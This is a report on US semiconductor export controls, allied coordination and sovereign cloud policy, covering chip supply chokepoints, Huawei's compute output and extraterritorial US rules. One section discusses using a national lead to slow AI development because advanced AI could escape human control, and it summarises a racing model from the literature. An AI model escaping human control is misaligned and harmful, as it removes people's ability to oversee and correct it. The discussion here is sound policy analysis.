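# Semiconductor export controls, allied coordination and sovereign cloud policy as means of controlling AI compute

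## How AI chips are made and who controls each step

Semiconductor export controls are government rules that restrict the sale abroad of computer chips and the machines that make them. Since October 2022, the United States has used these rules to limit China's access to AI compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. Most of this capacity consists of AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. American firms do not make all the machines needed to produce these chips, so the United States has sought matching rules from the Netherlands, Japan and other partner states (countries that cooperate with a leading power on technology, with or without a defence treaty). The European Union, whose firms and public bodies rent much of their computing from American companies, is using regulation and subsidies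 to reduce that dependence.

These policies are possible because a handful of companies dominate certain steps in making a chip. A step is a chokepoint if few suppliers can perform it and buyers cannot soon replace them. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, far more than any one country occupies. Only some of these matter much for export controls, and producing a single chip, such as an Nvidia data-centre processor, involves most of those.

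### Design and manufacture

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs its chips but owns no factories. The specialised design software it uses comes mainly from two other American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and from the German group Siemens. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon for much of the rest. The other large designers in *AI chip sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, are the American firm AMD and China's Huawei. Nvidia's lead is not secure. Broadcom, which helps Google develop its chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Together they had the computing power of two million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI compute.

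The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For nearly all advanced AI chips this means TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC took a record 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, by the market research firm TrendForce's count in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, as Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports from the same data. SMIC looks close to Samsung here, but the shares cover every sort of contract chip, down to cheap controllers for household appliances. At the advanced end there is hardly a contest: Stanford HAI finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC earned 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter from processes of the "7-nanometre" generation or finer, as the Korean reporter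 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, noted. (The nanometre figure is a trade label. A smaller number means more densely packed transistors, but it no longer measures any actual part of the chip.)

### Lithography, etching and deposition

Inside the factory the chip begins as a patch on a silicon wafer, a disc 30 centimetres across. Lithography prints the circuit on it. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, a machine projects the pattern of one layer onto the film with ultraviolet light, and a fluid then washes away the parts of the film that the light has made soluble. An old result in optics sets the finest detail that one exposure can print:

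smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the process. Engineers have reduced k to about 0.3, and it cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure.

A deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keeps a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water allows a numerical aperture of 1.35, compared with less than 1 in air. The smallest feature the machine can print is the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, multiplied by a process factor k. With k at 0.3, that is about 43 nanometres. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres, so the same formula gives about 12 nanometres, even though its numerical aperture is usually only 0.33.

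A chipmaker without EUV can still print patterns finer than 43 nanometres by splitting one dense layer into two, three or four sparser patterns and printing them one after another, a technique known as multiple patterning. This takes more machine time, and every added exposure has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres, so more chips come out faulty. SMIC has made 7-nanometre-class chips for Huawei this way. A ban on EUV alone therefore does not stop China from making such chips, which is why the disputes have moved on to the older immersion machines.

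EUV light is hard to produce and handle. Air and glass both absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. To generate the light, a powerful laser strikes about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning each into a glowing plasma. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Nikon of Japan also sells a small number of immersion DUV machines, so Tom's Hardware overstates ASML's position when it calls the company the sole supplier of advanced DUV tools. ASML buys its mirrors and lenses from Zeiss in Germany and builds light sources in California.

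ASML sold 48 EUV systems and 279 DUV systems in 2025, and its total sales were 32.7 billion euros, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The DUV figure includes simpler "dry" machines as well as the immersion type. The world's advanced chip factories therefore received fewer than fifty new EUV machines in a year of heavy demand. Each one fills a room and travels in many crates, so it would be hard to overlook at customs. AI chips, by contrast, ship in the hundreds of thousands and are small enough to carry in a suitcase.

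ASML continues to service its lithography machines after selling them. Servicing means the maintenance, spare parts, calibration and software that keep an installed machine working, and lithography machines need it constantly. In EUV machines, tin debris settles on the mirror that collects the light and dims it. In DUV machines, the laser chambers wear out and the lenses slowly degrade. The stages, which must position a wafer to within about a nanometre, drift out of alignment. The manufacturer's engineers correct these problems, often inside the customer's factory, with parts and diagnostic software that nobody else sells. ASML took in 8.2 billion euros from its installed machines in 2025, a quarter of its sales, though some of that came from upgrades rather than maintenance. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* attributes the 26% rise in this income to a larger number of machines in use, heavier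 use by some customers, and more upgrades. Restricting servicing gives a government some control over equipment that a rival already owns. A factory that lost servicing would keep running at first, but its output of working chips would fall as parts wore out, unless its own engineers learned to do the repairs.

Etching and deposition turn the printed pattern into a structure. Etching tools cut into the exposed areas, usually with an electrically charged gas. Deposition tools add films of metal or insulator, some only a few atoms thick. The wafer moves back and forth between these tools and the lithography machine to build up dozens of layers, which takes months. Measurement tools check for defects along the way. The American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron lead in etching and deposition, while KLA, also American, leads in measurement. Chinese toolmakers,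 including Naura and AMEC, compete far better in etching and deposition than in lithography.

Controls on chipmaking tools have two further limits. First, they take time to work. heise online's *Lithography systems* notes that more than a year passes between the delivery of a machine and the sale of chips from the new production line, so a ban on tools today has little effect on this year's chip supply. Second, US chipmakers also depend on China. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that they buy over 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths the industry needs.

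### Memory, packaging and the cloud

A processor of this kind can multiply numbers much faster than ordinary memory can supply them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows the gap. It is a stack of memory chips, joined by thousands of vertical connections and placed right beside the processor. Three companies supply nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Shares shift quickly among the three, but other companies have found it much harder to enter the market. China's CXMT raised its share of the whole market for DRAM, the type of memory from which HBM is built, from 4% to 10% over the same year, but Counterpoint does not list it among HBM suppliers.

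Packaging joins the processor and memory on a shared silicon base with very fine wiring. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS, and has raised its capacity target to 125,000 wafers a month, according to *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), an analysis by the research firm IDC. SemiMedia reports that ASE and its subsidiary SPIL, also Taiwanese, take orders that TSMC lacks the capacity to fill. A shortage of packaging or memory limits the output of AI chips just as a shortage of wafers does.

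The packaged chip then goes into a server in a data centre, whose owner either uses the server or rents it out. Cloud computing means renting computing power on demand over a network, as bare machines, tools for building software or finished applications. The largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (those three, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

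### Where the compute is

No government publishes a census of AI chips, so every national share is an estimate. The best current estimates, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, use customs records, which work well because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and must then export them. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

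An earlier Epoch AI survey of large AI chip clusters gave China a larger share, with 15% of their total performance as of May 2025, compared with about three-quarters in the United States. The survey covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because so little is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty because smugglers try to avoid customs records. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025, within a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of all the compute in China, which implies a Chinese total of about two million H100 equivalents. That would be 12% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the world, close to the customs figure.

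The evidence for Europe is thinner. A chart in *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), by the Japanese bank MUFG, puts the EU's share below 5%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario by European researchers, assumes roughly 5% for Europe as a whole, down from 6–7% in early 2025. Together, these sources suggest that the United States has about 75% of AI compute, China a little over 10%, the EU at most 5%, and all other countries the remaining 10% or so. The American share will probably grow, because the compute sold each quarter increases about 2.5-fold a year and recent purchases soon outweigh all earlier ones.

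These figures show where chips are, not who can give orders about them. A Microsoft data centre in Sweden adds to Europe's share, but Microsoft is subject to American law. Liu and Turobov compare where companies are headquartered with where supply chain activity takes place, and find wide gaps. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough by itself to give a government control.

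### Export licences and the Entity List

Governments exert power from these positions mainly through export licences, which permit a seller to send a particular item to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues them. Most goods don't need a licence. Whether one is required depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. When a licence is required, the rules usually also specify whether officials should presume approval, presume refusal or judge each application on its merits. Officials can also attach conditions. For example, a company that wants to sell the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to China must show that the sale will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

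The Entity List is the Bureau's register of foreign companies, institutes and individuals whose activities US officials consider contrary to American security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to sell to a listed party, even for goods that would otherwise ship freely. Listing does not ban all trade or freeze assets, and its severity varies. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and SMIC since 2020. SMIC's original terms presumed refusal only for items needed solely to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, and left most other items to case-by-case review. A listed company can evade the controls by buying through a company that is not on the list. Rules that apply to whole countries avoid this problem but burden many honest customers. American jurisdiction also extends to some goods made abroad with US technology, under the foreign direct product rule.

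### Three meanings of control

"Control over compute" can mean denial, allocation or security of supply, and arguments about export policy often slide from one to another.

Denial is keeping a rival from getting compute or the means to make it. Governments do this through the Entity List, licence rules that presume refusal, and bans on selling or servicing chipmaking tools. Denial works only if every capable supplier takes part. Otherwise, a firm in one country can sell what a firm in another is barred from selling, which is called backfilling. This is why the United States has tried to get the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls.

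Allocation means deciding which partners get compute, how much, and on what terms. It also works through licences, but officials expect to grant many and bargain over the conditions. Morales (2026) reports in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* that data centres in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia must now obtain export licences to receive Nvidia chips. The requirement supports denial, since smugglers had been routing chips through the region. It also gives the US government a say over how much compute these four partner states can install.

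Security of supply means being able to obtain and run compute without another state's consent. Chip subsidies and emergency powers over supply serve this goal, as do sovereign cloud rules, which aim for services that a foreign state can neither search nor switch off. The EU's June 2026 proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act addresses the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on non-EU providers for cloud and AI services, both described in the European Parliament research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

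Success in one of these aims can undercut another. The licensing that lets Washington ration chips among its partners also makes them dependent on Washington, which they want to avoid. Strength in one aim also doesn't guarantee strength in the others. The Netherlands could stop the supply of new EUV machines to any country, yet the EU, to which it belongs, has less than a twentieth of the world's AI compute, and most of the chips in the EU's data centres are American designs made in Taiwan.

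## Whether denying chipmaking tools limits a rival's AI compute

The United States has used its controls on China mainly to deny it AI compute. In October 2022 it barred sales of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, and of many tools for making advanced chips. The Commerce Department justified this on military grounds, saying China was using such chips in weapons, military planning and surveillance. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had described a broader aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the purpose as hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept that aim. According to Feith's Senate testimony, *AI and the American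 Dream* (2026), the plan calls for denying advanced compute to adversaries, tightening controls on chipmaking tools and pressing allies to match American rules instead of supplying what American firms can't.

Feith, a former National Security Council official, thinks chipmaking tools may be the most important export-control issue. A finished chip adds to China's compute once, whereas a tool keeps making chips for years.

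### Chokepoints and market leads

A tool ban works only if the tool is a chokepoint for the buyer over a given period. A tool is a chokepoint if the buyer cannot make the product without it, its suppliers are few enough for their governments to refuse together, and the buyer cannot build or find enough adequate substitutes before the period ends. The definition includes a period because a buyer with enough money and time can replace almost anything.

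A supplier has a market lead when its product is better, cheaper or more popular than the alternatives. A market lead is weaker than a chokepoint because buyers who lose access to the leader can still turn to those alternatives, though they pay more or get worse machines. Losing access at a chokepoint leaves a buyer making far fewer chips, or none.

Foreign firms lead China in etching and deposition. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Chinese machines for these steps are already at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though they may work more slowly and China could not immediately build enough to replace its Japanese ones. By contrast, ChinaTalk thinks Chinese advanced chipmaking might not recover for some years if the ASML lithography machines in Chinese factories stopped working.

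The case for tool controls rests on four premises:

1. Compute largely decides what AI a country can build and run.
2. Advanced AI chips need tools that only a few countries make.
3. China cannot replace those tools soon.
4. The delay is worth what it costs.

### How far compute decides capability

McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves compute as the one large American advantage. On this view, the advantage matters more each year because the compute behind a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Chinese developers broadly agree. DeepSeek, for example, has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper of December 2025.

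Yet Chinese models trail American ones by an average of only seven months, according to TIME. By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) was about three months behind the best public closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). At 4.2-fold growth a year, the leaders now use 2.3 times as much compute as they did seven months ago and 1.4 times as much as three months ago. But the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Better methods let a follower manage with somewhat less compute than the leader used, but the saving is hardly enough to explain a three-month lag when the gap in compute is sevenfold.

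Several things probably explain the difference. Training one model takes only part of a country's compute, so a Chinese lab can concentrate what it has. It can also learn from published research and through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers to millions of questions. Distillation helps a follower stay close but is less useful for overtaking the leader. The comparison also covers only public models, and American labs have stronger ones they have not released.

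Compute makes more difference to the scale at which a country can use AI. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, though low Chinese prices may account for some of that. The first premise therefore holds for the number of experiments a country can run and the number of users it can serve, but much less well for the quality of its best public model.

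The short lag is also poor evidence against *tool* controls, because they limit only the compute that China makes for itself, and Chinese labs use foreign chips too, whether smuggled, licensed or rented abroad. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, but went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's own engineers could not get a training run to finish.

### Which tools only a few countries make

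*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) cites a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that ASML held 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines. China accounted for roughly 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Chinese chipmakers would probably not spend so much abroad if a domestic supplier made equally good machines. The market research firm TrendForce finds that restrictions on important equipment and spare parts leave SMIC little room to expand its advanced output.

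The premise is weaker for packaging. Huawei's chips cannot match the transistor density of Nvidia's, so it plans to stack one layer of logic on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. The tools that align and join the layers come from firms such as EV Group of Austria and Besi of the Netherlands, and according to Epoch AI, export controls do not cover most of these tools. Chinese firms seem to be buying them, as they accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first half of the year.

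Stacking is easier with small phone chips than with large AI chips, because of how defects work. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of chips that escape them shrinks exponentially with area:

share of good chips = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

Epoch AI assumes that 70% of single-layer chips would work at 137 square millimetres, the size of a Huawei phone chip. At the same defect rate, only 12% would work at 800 square millimetres. A two-layer chip needs both layers to work, so the yield would fall to about half for the phone chips and below 2% for the large ones. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding, its two-layer design, in an AI chip until 2030.

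### Chips and memory made in China

The same arithmetic applies to Huawei's current AI chips. Its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two pieces of logic silicon (dies) of about 665 square millimetres each. For its successor, the Ascend 950, Huawei cut the die size to about 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate in the phone example, this would raise the share of good dies from 18% to 35%, but make the chip less powerful.

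SMIC's yields are uncertain. Its most reliable advanced process is N+2. TrendForce estimates that only about 20% of chips work when made on the denser N+3 and N+4, which need more multiple patterning. Tom's Hardware gives the same figure for Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer that uses SMIC. Epoch AI believes that the Ascend 950 uses N+3, which would make it very wasteful to produce if the yield estimate is right. JP Morgan, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimates that turning a bare wafer into finished Ascend chips takes about eight months, compared with three at TSMC for similar processes.

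Even so, Huawei may not be limited by its supply of logic dies. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. Much of this capacity runs on foreign machines, including immersion lithography machines that Chinese chipmakers hurried to buy before Dutch licence rules took full effect at the start of 2024. A ban on new sales slows expansion, but those machines can keep running unless servicing ends too.

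Memory is the tighter limit on China's output of AI chips. Chinese firms built up about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls on it took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year: about 510,000 with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, 750,000 with ordinary, slower memory, and 240,000 with Chinese HBM. The Chinese HBM supply is growing fast from a low base. CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and may reach 100,000 a month in 2028. Tool controls matter for HBM too, because they cover the machines that fill the vertical connections in a stack with metal.

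### How much compute Huawei produces

A company's output of AI compute is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 give the following, with Nvidia's H100 as the unit of performance:

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average performance per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
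| AI compute, in H100 equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 times |

Huawei's chips provide less than 4% of the total computing performance of Nvidia's, although Huawei makes a quarter as many. To match Nvidia with chips of this quality, Huawei would have to make about 39 million of them.

The chip count is the least certain input. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a target of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, including some from inventory. At two dies a chip, that is at most 800,000 chips, which would reduce Huawei's share to about 2%. McGuire assumed a million chips and got under 3%. The Institute for Progress, which Feith cites, estimates 1–2% of American production. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives less than 1%, but counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips. Epoch AI's uncertainty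 range for Huawei reaches 6% at the top. These estimates rely on many of the same company announcements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Still, even if they were wrong by a factor of three, Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia.

Huawei would produce much less computing power if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028, Nvidia is projected to have 11 times as much HBM and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which still leaves a gap of about 100-fold. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would reach 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

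Tool controls do not account for all of this. The United States also bars Huawei from ordering chips at TSMC and from buying HBM. Huawei got around the TSMC ban through an intermediary, Sophgo, and obtained nearly three million dies, by McGuire's count. The restrictions reinforce one another, since a ban on tools would achieve little if Huawei could have its chips made in Taiwan.

### Checking the performance gap

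Feith told senators that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. The figure of 17 comes from McGuire's comparison of the product plans the two companies published in 2025, so the testimony does not independently confirm it. Epoch AI separately calculated a current ratio of 6.75, near the middle of Feith's range, by comparing Nvidia's B300, which can perform 13.5 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, with Huawei's Ascend 950, which can perform two quadrillion. It expected the ratio to be 17.5 in 2027.

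In September 2026 Huawei moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters to early 2027, and it expects roughly twice the performance of the 950, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). By Epoch AI's figures, Rubin, Nvidia's new generation, is about nine times as powerful as the 960, so if Huawei keeps to its new date, the gap in 2027 will be closer to nine than to 17. Huawei may not be able to make the chip in quantity, however. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the company admitted, at the event where it announced the new date, that supply cannot keep up.

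These ratios all compare peak arithmetic, and Huawei does better on some other measures. The B300 has only twice the memory bandwidth of the better version of the 950, and bandwidth matters more than arithmetic for some of the work of running models. If the Huawei chip costs $20,000 and Nvidia's $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two offer equal bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of the chip's computing power unused.

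Lithography directly accounts for part of the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. TSMC's process for Rubin fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly twice as many as SMIC's N+3, which fits about 113 million. Poor yields, also linked to multiple patterning, probably explain Huawei's smaller dies. The rest of the gap comes from design, power and packaging, in which Nvidia would presumably lead even without export controls.

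### China's own lithography machines

The premise that China cannot soon replace foreign tools became much less secure in July 2026, when anonymous sources told The Information and Reuters that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun series production of immersion DUV machines. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) gives an expected output of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day.

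That forecast could still be right, since five machines are not commercial scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at about 130 a year, presumably excluding the simpler dry type. The Chinese machines reportedly lag behind ASML's (Evertiq, *Kina inleder serieproduktion av egen DUV-litografiutrustning*, 2026). Speed and alignment will matter most, because multiple patterning depends on both and a new model is likely to be weakest in them. But if 20 machines do reach factories in 2027 and print advanced chips at tolerable yields, the forecast of the mid-2030s will look far too late.

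Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known lithography firm, offers weaker evidence. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports the firm's claim that Chinese suppliers provide over 90% of the key components in its latest lithography machines. Those seem to be older dry machines, and a high share of local parts does not help a machine print finer lines.

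Chinese EUV machines are further off. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) relays a December 2025 Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generates EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. In October 2026, another Chinese firm showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines run at several hundred watts. Each exposure needs a certain dose of light, so a 15-watt machine would take well over ten times as long.

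On this evidence, EUV machines are likely to remain a chokepoint until about 2030, and perhaps for some years after. Immersion machines are also a chokepoint now, but they can't be relied on to remain one for a decade.

### Whether the delay is worth its cost

Many critics say the controls hasten China's independence from Western chip technology. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a "whole-of-nation effort" to do without it. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that without American chips, China will get better at making its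 own, and that American leadership will suffer. Tech Policy Press finds the controls' results increasingly hard to defend when judged against their aim of preserving the American lead.

Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without any comparable controls, and that its drive for self-reliance in chips is older than the recent restrictions. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks China would have been content to keep buying from abroad, but it does not settle how much the controls have sped China up. SMIC and CXMT would have little reason to take a first-generation Chinese lithography machine if they could buy any ASML model, and a toolmaker learns a great deal from its first customers.

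The objection has more force against bans on chips. When Chinese labs cannot buy from Nvidia, they turn to Huawei and help find and fix faults in its software. A ban on tools does not send customers to Huawei in this way, and it restricts what Huawei can make. This is why the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes broad chip bans but supports allied restrictions on the most advanced tools. It calls these tools a significant near-term chokepoint and thinks controlling them slows China far more effectively than blanket limits on chips (ITIF, 2025).

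The benefits and drawbacks of a ban also vary by tool. In etching and deposition, where Chinese machines are nearly good enough, a ban mostly moves sales from American and Japanese firms to Chinese ones. In lithography, a ban delays China by several years, but it also reduces ASML's revenue, causes disputes with partner states and risks Chinese retaliation. Whether the delay justifies these drawbacks depends on how the United States uses the time.

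### Whether a lead buys room for caution

Some people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control want the United States to use any lead over its rivals to slow down. A developer with a rival close behind has to release each system quickly, but one with a long lead can spend part of it on testing and safety research and still be first.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this reasoning mathematically. In a simple version, two teams compete to build a powerful system. Each chooses a level of precaution, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its system will be safe. Precaution slows a team down, so the team with the higher capability minus precaution wins. The leader starts ahead in capability by Δ. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team minds losing. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's safe system as highly as its own, and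 at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

To overtake, the follower must cut its own precaution to just under *s* − Δ, and that is then its chance of a safe victory. If it stays behind, the leader's victory is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to it. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* greater than Δ ÷ *e*. The most precaution that the leader can afford is

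*s* = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a precaution level of 0.4. Doubling the lead raises this to 0.8, but if whatever doubled the lead also doubled the enmity, the level stays at 0.4.

The usual objection to the safety argument is that controls speed up racing, which is a claim about *e*. A government that sees another trying to hold back its economy and army will mind losing more and be less willing to agree on joint limits. It may also spend more on catching up, which reduces Δ. Nobody has measured *e*, so we cannot determine from the model which effect is larger. In the model, however, a longer lead is not enough if hostility grows in proportion.

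The lead in the model is also a lead in capability, not compute. American controls have helped to produce a very large gap in compute, but the best public Chinese models lag the best American ones by only months. The closest competitor of a leading American lab is usually another American lab, which export controls on China do not slow. To use the national lead for caution, American labs would have to slow down together, by agreement or by law. Feith instead argued to the Senate that America must win the race and that strict controls abroad are compatible with light regulation at home.

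Chips made on a new machine go on sale more than a year after the machine is delivered, so a tool ban imposed at the end of 2026 would hardly reduce Chinese compute before 2028. A government that expects the dangerous period to come sooner would gain little time from new tool controls and would have to rely on the lead that existing controls have already produced.

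## How US law reaches machines made in other countries

ASML builds its lithography machines in the Netherlands and needs a Dutch licence to export the advanced ones. American regulations can require it to get a US licence as well. A rule that restricts what firms in another country may sell is called an extraterritorial control. The United States has used such controls much more since 2020, to stop foreign firms from supplying what American firms are barred from selling.

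### When an item is subject to US rules

An exporter has to determine whether an item is "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, meaning that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over it. The exporter also has to determine whether the particular sale needs a licence, since many do not.

BIS's *Part 734* sets out which items are subject to US export regulations. Anything inside the United States is subject to them, even goods passing through between two foreign countries. So is anything of US origin, wherever it is. An American laser part in a Dutch warehouse is still under US rules when ASML sends it to China as a spare. A machine made abroad is subject if it contains too much controlled American content, or if it was produced using certain American technology.

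The test of content is called *de minimis*, after the legal maxim that the law ignores trifles:

share of US content = value of controlled US parts ÷ value of the finished item

The limit on American content is normally 25%, but it is 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea. According to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, American parts broadly count only if they would need permission to be exported to the same destination on their own. The same machine may therefore have a lot of controlled content when it goes to China and none when it goes to Germany. Manufacturers can get below the limit by replacing American parts, which is one reason American suppliers dislike the test.

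The foreign direct product rule does not depend on the amount of American content. It depends on how someone made the item. A direct product is the immediate result of using a technology or a piece of software. The rule has several versions, each of which combines a type of product with a destination or buyer, and a sale must match both. The seller must also know, or have reason to know, where the item is going. A foreign-made item can match the product half in these ways:

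- Its maker used listed American technology or software, for example to design a chip.
- Its maker used a plant or essential equipment that itself came from such technology. TSMC does this when it makes a chip with an Applied Materials machine.
- The item is a chipmaking tool and contains a part from such a plant. One TSMC chip in the control electronics of a Dutch machine can be enough.

The last of these applies only to chipmaking tools, but it covers nearly all of them. For other goods, according to BIS guidance, a covered part does not necessarily bring the larger product under US rules. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS found American equipment so common in chip factories that it presumes any chip was made with some. A seller whose tool contains a chip has to resolve that presumption before shipping. Since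 modern tools are full of chips, whether US rules apply usually depends on who is buying and where.

### From Huawei to chipmaking tools

The United States had a narrow rule of this kind for decades before using it against Huawei. After BIS listed Huawei in 2019, TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. In August it dropped the design condition so that Huawei could not buy similar chips from someone else. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. BIS also enforced the rule against the disk-drive maker Seagate, which agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives.

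In February 2022, BIS gathered the versions of the rule into one section (Federal Register, 2022). Within weeks, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it added versions for Russia and Belarus and exempted partner states that adopted similar controls.

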